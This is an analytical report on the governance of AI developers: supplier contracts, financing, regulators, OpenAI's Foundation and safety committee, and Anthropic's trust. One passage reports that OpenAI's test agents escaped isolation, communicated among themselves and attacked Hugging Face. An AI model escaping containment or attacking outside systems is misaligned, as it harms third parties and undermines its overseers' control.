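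| Financial stake | Share of profits, reportedly capped at $92bn | About 27% of OpenAI Group PBC | Still a major shareholder |
| Models and products | Exclusive rights until AGI | Exclusive until AGI, with rights lasting to 2032 | Non-exclusive licence to 2032 |
| OpenAI's revenue share | Payments to Microsoft | Payments until experts verify AGI | Payments to 2030, with a total cap |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only on Azure | API mostly on Azure, other products anywhere | Any cloud, but normally Azure first |
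| Computing supply | Exclusive supplier, later a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal, but $250bn of new Azure purchases | Primary cloud partner |

An investor's rights to a developer's technology limit what the board can achieve by stopping work. During the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Even if OpenAI's directors had closed the company, they could not have taken back what Microsoft was already entitled to use.

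The October 2025 agreement extends this problem to models that OpenAI never releases. It gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models intended only for internal use, until experts verify AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. Microsoft may therefore still have a right to a new model that the board decides is too dangerous to sell. Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI come with "appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not define.

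The changes also ended OpenAI's power to terminate Microsoft's exclusive rights by declaring on its own that it had reached AGI. Since October 2025, an independent panel has had to verify any such declaration. Since April 2026, the revenue share has been set to run until 2030 whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI. OpenAI's directors can no longer end these payments by declaring AGI, so they have less financial reason to declare it early.

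### Exclusivity

An exclusive contract makes it harder for a board to change suppliers. If OpenAI's directors had fallen out with Microsoft in 2022, they could not simply have moved the company's work to Amazon.

Exclusivity can also affect how a company releases a model. At least one developer that the FTC studied had to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it offered through its own API, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. A cautious board might want to launch there first to watch a small group of the company's own customers use the model before allowing wider access. The board could still withhold the model from everyone, because the clause did not require the developer to release anything.

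OpenAI found Microsoft's exclusivity a commercial burden too. In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the partnership limited the company's reach among business customers, according to index.vn. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity that month. By then OpenAI had another large supplier and investor in Amazon, with which it had agreed in February to expand its cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years. The timing suggests that these rights weaken when a developer has good alternatives, though Microsoft also benefited because it no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue.

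### Control over computing supply

A supplier may be able to put pressure on a developer, even without exclusivity, if the developer cannot replace the computing power quickly or has to pay for it even if it goes unused.

Anthropic has promised minimum payments to its three large cloud suppliers, whether or not it uses the capacity. It must spend about $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The minimum for Microsoft is $47.2 billion by June 2033, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic can end each contract only if that supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the problem.

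These minimum payments, about $272 billion in total, make it more expensive for Anthropic to be cautious. If its board delayed a model for six months, the company would lose sales but still have to pay for the computers that would have run it. That would discourage a delay even if the suppliers made no threats.

Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX that also develops competing models, about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is available. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. This gives Anthropic's directors more freedom to cut spending than a long contract with a high minimum would, but a competitor could leave them three months to replace a large amount of computing power.

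Anthropic's stock market listing gave it more room to deal with both. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale that accompanied it. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the year after September 2026. At that rate, the new money alone could cover the payments for

*117 ÷ 70.7 ≈ 1.65 years*

or about 20 months. The calculation ignores both revenue and other costs, such as salaries, and the payments will probably rise, since Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion. Still, the directors can now pay for a long delay in a way that few boards of private AI companies could.

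### How supplier finance works

In supplier finance, a supplier lends money to a customer or buys its shares, and the customer spends much of the money on the supplier's products. The supplier gains a sale and an investment. The customer gets equipment it could not otherwise afford, but its supplier is now also its lender or shareholder.

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. One company told the press that it negotiated its investments and cloud contracts separately, but FTC staff found internal documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the chance of a large spending commitment first among its reasons for a partnership.

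Anthropic agreed to lease computing equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom for five years at a cost of about $125.2 billion, and Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the contract, Anthropic can never draw this loan in cash. Broadcom accepts a note, a promise to pay later, in place of part of the rent.

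The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. On a $10 billion note, Anthropic would owe an extra $930 million after a year at the lower rate, or $1.36 billion at the higher one.

The loan could also become unavailable just when Anthropic needed it. Certain defaults would make much of the remaining rent due at once while limiting Anthropic's ability to pay it with notes, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "potential conflicts of interest" because Broadcom both supplies its hardware and finances it. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its listing, so it may never face this risk.

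### The private sale of November 2026

When Anthropic listed, seven technology companies bought stock from it in a separate private sale. Anthropic (2026) announced that they had paid the public offering price of $83 a share, or about $26 billion in total, for non-voting Class N shares.

| Buyer | Amount | Business with Anthropic or its industry |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10bn | Cloud services and AI chips |
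| Nvidia | $10bn | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5bn | AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1bn | Leased computing equipment and loans |
| Microsoft | $1bn | Cloud services |
| Micron | $1bn | Memory chips |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5bn | Chip manufacturing |

Google had already promised much of this money. It had bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock earlier in 2026 and had promised up to $20 billion more in financing, subject to conditions. It also had an option to buy shares at the listing, and any purchase would reduce the promised financing by up to $10 billion. Google used the option in full, so Anthropic received $10 billion at once and the amount it could request later fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

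AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. The $2.5 billion it paid in November counted towards this commitment. As the chips reach the agreed milestones, AMD will owe nothing for the first $2.5 billion of stock and at most $2.5 billion after that.

Google and AMD therefore brought forward $12.5 billion that they had already promised, nearly half of the sale. Nvidia had also agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors suggest that Nvidia's purchase fulfilled this agreement, though neither Nvidia nor Anthropic has confirmed it. If they are right, no more than $3.5 billion of the $26 billion was newly committed.

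The sale reduced suppliers' influence over Anthropic in one respect, because a supplier can no longer withhold money it has already paid. Before November, Google's financing depended partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google could defer payment if revenue fell short.

Suppose such a condition sets a revenue target of $60 billion and Anthropic expects $65 billion. If the directors held back a model for safety reasons, at a cost of $8 billion in sales, revenue would fall to $57 billion, and Google could then postpone its funding as well. Anthropic blacked out the real targets in the published contracts, but it says it has always exceeded them.

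This risk remains for the $10 billion that Google has not yet paid. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. AMD's remaining commitment depends on its chips. Unlike SoftBank's 2025 condition, none of these terms requires directors to vote for a new corporate structure. But a board that decided to expand more slowly could delay the money, so the terms encourage growth.

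### How the UK authority judged the partnerships

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether suppliers had gained enough influence over AI developers for merger law to apply. Under UK law, the CMA can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, even without a majority of votes, if the businesses also meet certain size tests.

It closed all three cases, for different reasons:

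- **Amazon and Anthropic:** In September 2024 the CMA found that Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of the market were too small for a review. It did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
- **Google and Anthropic:** In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence through the partnership.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI:** In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It found that this had not since grown into control, so there was no new merger to review.

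The three cases had similar outcomes, but only the Google decision is evidence that a developer was independent of its supplier. The Amazon decision provides almost no evidence either way. The Microsoft decision is evidence against independence, since the CMA accepted that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's commercial policy and closed the case because that influence was not new.

The CMA also made these decisions before most of the contracts described above, such as Google's 2026 promise of up to $20 billion. The legal test is whether one company can influence another, so even a finding of material influence does not prove that the company has done so.

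### Have suppliers used their leverage?

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI are the clearest evidence that a supplier can influence an AI developer's board. In 2023, its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped to reverse the board's decision to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. That influence came from the money and jobs Microsoft could offer rather than from any contractual right over the board. In 2025, Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's recapitalisation in a deal that also extended its rights to OpenAI's technology. This was ordinary bargaining, but it shows that OpenAI's directors had to satisfy a supplier before they could change the company's structure.

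There is no publicly documented case in which Google, Amazon or Broadcom withheld computing power or money to change a decision by Anthropic's board. Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that they have used those rights to pressure the company.

Suppliers may be reluctant to cut off an AI developer partly because they would lose revenue. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which 陆 estimates was about 70% of its AI revenue (*OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, 2026). In the following quarter it earned $10 billion from them, nearly 11% of all its revenue (24matins, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*, 2026). Microsoft can hardly cut off a customer of that size over one disagreement. Broadcom similarly expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027.

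Suppliers have not always seen themselves as so dependent. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that its investment carried limited risk, because it could resell the computers or use them itself if its AI partner ran out of money. The document dates from 2024 or earlier, when developers' commitments were in the billions. Capacity worth $100 billion would be much harder to resell, unless other developers were already waiting for it.

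Evidence may also be lacking because outsiders cannot see much of what happens. Anthropic removed prices, revenue targets and capacity milestones from its published contracts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 business relationships. Both sides named each other in only four.

Leverage can also influence a board without anyone using it. Directors who know that a delay would put $10 billion of financing at risk may never propose one, and Google would then have no reason to object. Board minutes or internal emails could show whether this happens. The FTC staff had access to some internal documents, but their discussion of control rights gives no example of a supplier overruling or deterring a board, and they blacked out some of their findings.

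## OpenAI's nonprofit control after the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. The OpenAI Foundation exchanged its claim to profits above the old caps for ordinary shares and kept the right to choose the company's directors.

At closing, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft owned roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI.

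### Where the Foundation's power comes from

The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N common stock, rather than from its 26% stake. (Anthropic's non-voting shares, also called Class N, are unrelated.) Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds this stock. The Foundation's board can also remove them.

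New funding therefore shrinks the Foundation's stake without touching its power of appointment. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If investors received newly issued shares for all of it, the Foundation's stake fell to

*26% × 730 ÷ 852 ≈ 22.3%*

which Not For Private Gain (2026) values at about $190 billion. The Foundation became $60 billion richer on paper, owned less of the company, and could still appoint every director.

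The nonprofit is not the only party that can remove directors. Shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which cites the company's certificate of incorporation. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, or three people on a board of nine.

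Shareholders would find it hard to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. If every share counts equally and the Foundation votes its 22.3% against removal, about 86% of the remaining shares would have to be in favour. That would require Microsoft's support, unless Microsoft has sold much of its stake. Each funding round makes removal a little easier. But the Foundation would choose the replacement, so shareholders could not install a friendlier director.

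The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the further the price exceeds that level. The company was worth about $500 billion when the restructuring closed, so the threshold is a valuation of roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. The 2026 round put the share price at about 1.46 times its level when the restructuring closed, so it would still have to rise nearly sevenfold to reach the threshold. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot calculate its value.

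In return, the Foundation gave up running the business. Before 2025, the nonprofit controlled the company's management, and OpenAI had reserved the governance of AGI for it. Now OpenAI Group's board makes ordinary business decisions. The Foundation has a direct say over safety and security, and the company needs its written approval for a few other steps, such as changing the mission, selling the company, or creating new shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation may also give up all its Class N stock if its board decides to.

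### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plans in October 2024, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, worked alongside her. Both agreed not to object to the recapitalisation in return for commitments that are nearly the same in each state, but neither formally approved it. The table lists the main commitments.

| Commitment | What it requires | Who can enforce it, besides the attorneys general |
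|---|---|---|
| Choice of directors | Only the Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation, as holder of the Class N stock |
| Mission first | Directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | The Foundation, by replacing directors, and possibly large shareholders in court |
| Safety committee | A Foundation committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release | The Foundation, under a contract with the company |
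| Support | The company gives the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | The Foundation, whose own view of its needs prevails |
| Independent majority | Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent, in that board's judgment | The Foundation, by choosing other directors |
| Public reports | The company reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | The Foundation, by replacing directors |
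| Separate directors | Within a year, two Foundation directors do not sit on the company's board | No one |
| Notice | The Foundation gives 21 days' warning before agreeing to certain changes | No one |

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office can take a dispute over its agreement with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. It applies only to the two parties that signed it, so an employee or a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken it can only complain to Bonta's office. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Both offices reserved the right to go to court, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

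OpenAI must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta three weeks' notice before a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a significant cut in the Foundation's Class N rights, or a move of the Foundation's or the company's headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. The agreement doesn't let him veto it, but three weeks may be long enough for him to ask a court to block it.

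The mission-first rule goes well beyond ordinary law on public benefit corporations. Suppose a new model would earn shareholders $10 billion but might help criminals break into hospital computers. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh the danger against that gain, but OpenAI's directors must disregard the gain.

Directors can still consider profit indirectly. A director might argue that OpenAI needs the $10 billion to stay ahead of less careful competitors, and that staying ahead serves the mission. A court would probably struggle to separate that argument from a concern for profit. OpenAI has also not published which decisions it counts as "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

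The attorneys general also had the company adopt OpenAI's Charter as the principles by which it pursues its mission. The Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Keeping this promise could cost shareholders almost all of their investment. But the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so, as Not For Private Gain points out, it does not legally bind the company.

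### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Bret Taylor as chair and Sam Altman as a member. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its current authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He may still attend all of the Group's board and committee meetings, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive. Unlike Microsoft's former observer, he also chairs the committee that can halt a release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

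Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had also held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence so far that the nonprofit can slow down a product the company wants to sell. But Kolter did not describe a conflict, and the public does not know which models were delayed, why, or for how long. A delay of a few days would hardly test whether the committee can withstand financial pressure.

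In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Around 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server, the company patched the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

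*Not For Private Gain* treats the episode as a possible breach of the mission-first rule. The evidence for that is thin, since engineers can misjudge a danger without considering shareholders. The incident is more useful as evidence of what the committee gets to hear. The committee reviews models before release, so the company has to bring it a finished product. But staff decide within hours whether to keep a test running, and nobody outside OpenAI knows if they told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

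The committee may therefore have less real authority than its formal powers suggest. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for its grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor told the court that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This description is odd because the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety. OpenAI did later give the committee oversight of its investigation into the attack.

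### The same people on both boards

In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors made up the entire board of OpenAI Group. When the Foundation considers whether to remove one of the company's directors, most of its own directors are therefore judging themselves or a fellow member of the company's board.

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit tried to impose its values on the for-profit in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, and the safety committee has since delayed at least two models. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen therefore overstated his case when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

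Not For Private Gain, co-written by a former OpenAI employee, argues that if the directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards come to identify mainly with the company, the Foundation's right to appoint them will do very little for the mission. It would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft, leaving the nonprofit's board independent of investors but not of management.

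OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because a separate Foundation board that met a few times a year would know much less about the company and might approve whatever management proposed. The shared directors are better informed, but they owe duties to two organisations whose interests may differ. California requires them to take annual training on those duties, and the company's own chief compliance officer provides it with outside lawyers.

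Kolter's position avoids much of the problem, because he sees the company's board papers but has no duty to its shareholders. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave the same position to Paul Christiano, who also joined the safety committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He has warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). Given that warning, he was probably not chosen to be a compliant director.

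Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline for a second separate director, and it clearly meets Delaware's version of the requirement. California's slightly different wording calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that one of the 2025 directors had to leave the company's board. None of them has, though Christiano's appointment serves the same purpose.

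### What the directors own and whom they do business with

The California agreement requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board decides which directors meet this standard. Unlike OpenAI's 2019 rules, the agreement sets no specific limit on directors' shareholdings, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

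Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so on a narrow reading the company easily meets the requirement. But six of OpenAI Group's nine directors have business ties to OpenAI or its industry. Not For Private Gain lists them, drawing partly on The OpenAI Files, a collection of documents about the company that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published:

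- Bret Taylor, the chair, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince runs the bank BNY. Both banks are customers, and both men joined the two boards in July 2026.
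- Altman has invested in several companies that supply OpenAI or work with it.

These ties vary greatly in strength. A six-month delay to a model would barely affect BNY, whereas Sierra's products depend on OpenAI's technology. Customers differ from shareholders in wanting low prices, but customers waiting for a better model and shareholders waiting for its revenue would both want OpenAI to release it sooner.

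After a listing, stock exchange rules might disqualify some of these directors as independent, though not necessarily those with the largest employers. The New York Stock Exchange's limit on business ties rises with the revenue of a director's employer. The chief executive of a bank with $20 billion in revenue would still qualify if the bank paid OpenAI $400 million a year, while the limit for a startup with $200 million in revenue would be $4 million a year.

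### Altman's investments

Altman reportedly took no equity in the new company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. His financial interest is in OpenAI's suppliers and partners. Disclosures in the Musk case valued his stakes in companies that had dealt with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

A chief executive in that position has an unusual incentive to let OpenAI overpay suppliers he partly owns. If he owned a fifth of a supplier and no shares in OpenAI, every $100 million that OpenAI overpaid it would make him $20 million richer and cost him nothing. Shares in OpenAI would give him a reason to bargain harder, but also to resist costly safety measures.

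The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported Altman's testimony about three deals, including one with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to look into working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed an energy agreement in 2024. Altman said he "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the companies explored a larger deal.

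Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading OpenAI's 2024 talks with Reddit, another company on the list, about a content partnership. Altman replied that he had other people in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms. Molo also brought up OpenAI's $10 billion computing deal with the chipmaker Cerebras, but Altman's $3.2 million stake in Cerebras is too small to explain a purchase of that size.

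Recusal works well for the final vote but does much less to address conflicts of interest earlier, when someone decides which suppliers to consider. Altman had already recommended Helion to OpenAI's board before he recused himself. He acknowledged in court that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went on securing energy and computing power, GeekWire reported, and for part of that period he also chaired Helion's board. Even if a chief executive leaves the room for the vote, directors who received the proposal from him know that he has invested in the company.

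### A charity that depends on the share price

The Foundation itself now has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. If a cautious decision cut the company's value by a third, the Foundation would lose about $63 billion on paper. That is two and a half times the $25 billion it has promised to spend on health research and protecting society from the risks of AI.

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presents this as an advantage, because the more the company succeeds, the more money the Foundation has to give away. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that some observers compare the Foundation to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs and uses its stake to fund scientific research. The comparison shows that a foundation can own a successful company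 and do a lot of good. It is less reassuring about safety, because a drug company needs a regulator's permission before it sells a new medicine, so nobody relies on its owner to keep dangerous products off the market.

Not For Private Gain raises particular concern about the warrant, which could lead the Foundation to prefer speed because the shares must rise tenfold within a fixed period for it to pay out. Any single decision probably has little effect. A six-month delay in 2026 would not necessarily lower the share price in 2040, and a disaster could make the warrant worthless. Directors also gain nothing personally when the charity's shares rise. Still, a director who wants to cure diseases has an unselfish reason to keep the valuation high, and the mission-first rule does not clearly forbid her from considering it.

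Other critics think the Foundation received too little. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the company, because it was giving up the profits from a future in which AGI goes well. OpenAI says the warrant addresses this concern, but outsiders cannot verify that without knowing the warrant's terms.

### Why the regulators did not object

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Jennings wanted OpenAI to put its safety mission ahead of its financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and treat the nonprofit fairly, both financially and in access to technology. Her office hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser. The office concluded its review after more than a year, once OpenAI had accepted the conditions.

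According to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025), Bonta gave similar reasons and also cited OpenAI's promise to stay in California. He based his decision on information from OpenAI, including its statement that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. If OpenAI left out important facts, his promise not to object no longer holds.

Both officials were comparing the final deal with OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, under which the nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no control over the company. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* had argued that removing the nonprofit's control would violate its directors' duty to the public. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused another coalition, made up of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, of "serious misconceptions" about the company's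 charitable focus. By then OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Even Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal, but it maintained that the restructuring as a whole went against OpenAI's charitable purpose.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well OpenAI has kept its commitments. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain could confirm a few of them, such as the Foundation's holding of the Class N stock and the committee's power to delay models. It had to assume OpenAI was complying with many others, because the contracts and the meetings with the attorneys general are confidential. OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report on the mission, which was due that autumn.

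### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sought much more than the attorneys general had. He asked the court to undo the recapitalisation, remove Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts, and award tens of billions of dollars, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. Shortly before the trial, he dropped his claim to damages for himself and asked that the money go to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI argued that he was trying to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

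Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The outcome removed an immediate threat to the new structure but did not settle whether the restructuring was lawful. It also concerned only Musk's claims, and the attorneys general remain free to enforce their agreements. The testimony was the most useful part of the trial for outsiders because it included Kolter's account of the delayed models and Altman's account of his recusals.

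### The postponed stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but within weeks was considering a delay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company might wait until 2027 because technology shares were so volatile. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, also attributed the possible delay to Altman waiting for a $1 trillion valuation. The appointment of Vélez and Vince in July looked like preparation for going public, and in August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

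On 12 September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that he was happy to do the necessary work on safety as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). The decision is weak evidence that safety prevailed over money, because OpenAI had been considering the same delay in June for financial reasons. Altman may well have meant what he said, though, since the Hugging Face attack was so recent.

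A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation keeps its rights as long as it holds the Class N stock, and the company cannot give new shareholders a vote on directors without the Foundation's approval. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the safety committee's contract would remain in force after a listing. Because the Foundation chooses every director, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, which stock exchanges exempt from having a majority of independent directors. OpenAI's promise to California would then be the main remaining requirement for an independent majority.

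Listing OpenAI's shares on a stock exchange would also make it easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit. At a valuation of $852 billion, the stake needed to sue would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million. An investor who objected to a model's delay could afford that stake, as could a wealthy supporter of AI safety who thought the directors had released a model too soon.

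## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and employee votes

Anthropic listed on the stock market two months after OpenAI had ruled out a listing for the year. It priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and they were due to start trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). That price was above the IPO's price range and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026). By the time the offering closed on 20 November, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares, roughly 6% of the company.

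These investors own part of the business but have almost no control over it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and a company owned by seven of the founders has the majority in other shareholder votes. Employees have their own vote on a few subjects.

The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors and owns stock worth about $190 billion. Anthropic's trustees own no stock in the company, but its founders and employees own a great deal and have powers that can limit what the trustees do.

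### How Anthropic designed the Trust

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 to fill an accountability gap in public benefit corporation law. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes the aim as giving directors the right incentives at "key junctures" when the company's decisions could have consequences far beyond Anthropic.

Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave all of them to the Trust. The shares let the trustees elect a gradually growing number of directors, as the company's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Other shareholders therefore still chose most of the board at first.

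The trustees advise Anthropic's board and choose directors. Anthropic's S-1 explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

If the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model, they can tell the board. If the directors disagree, the trustees can remove the ones they elected and appoint others, who can then vote to stop the release. This process could work against a slow change of direction, but it is poorly suited to stopping a release planned for the following week.

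According to loops, the charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to intervene.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. A right to block decisions would be much stronger than a right to be told about them. The two accounts may describe the same power, since a trust that elects most of the board can usually block a decision through its directors.

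### Who could overrule the trustees

Under the 2023 design, large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which was an important limit on the Trust's independence.

Critics saw shareholders' apparent power over the Trust as a possible fatal weakness. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. It argued that the company had never publicly shown that the trustees could act against shareholders' wishes.

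The charter seemed to offer more protection. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier version appeared to keep the Class T shares in existence forever unless the Trust chose to convert them, though the writer suspected this reading missed something. loops reached a similar conclusion about the September 2026 charter, which required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes to turn Class T into ordinary stock.

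loops therefore reasoned that the way to dismantle the Trust must lie in the trust agreement, which was not public. The charter protected the Trust's share, but shareholders did not need to take the share away if they could change the body that held it.

The Trust was apparently a party to another unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, and loops thought it might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. There is no evidence that it did. But outsiders could not tell how free the trustees were without reading the agreement, and loops called on Anthropic to publish both documents.

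The only figure for the required majority comes from a weak source, Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page whose entries an AI model checks. The page gives a threshold of 75% of the voting power until November 2025. This was one of two routes, and the other used majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. Non-voting preferred stock did not count towards the 75%, so a supplier holding only such stock could not have helped to reach it.

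If the figure is right, holders of just over a quarter of the votes could have protected the Trust from the first route. A trustee who planned to oppose both the founders and the investors would still have had reason to worry about the second route.

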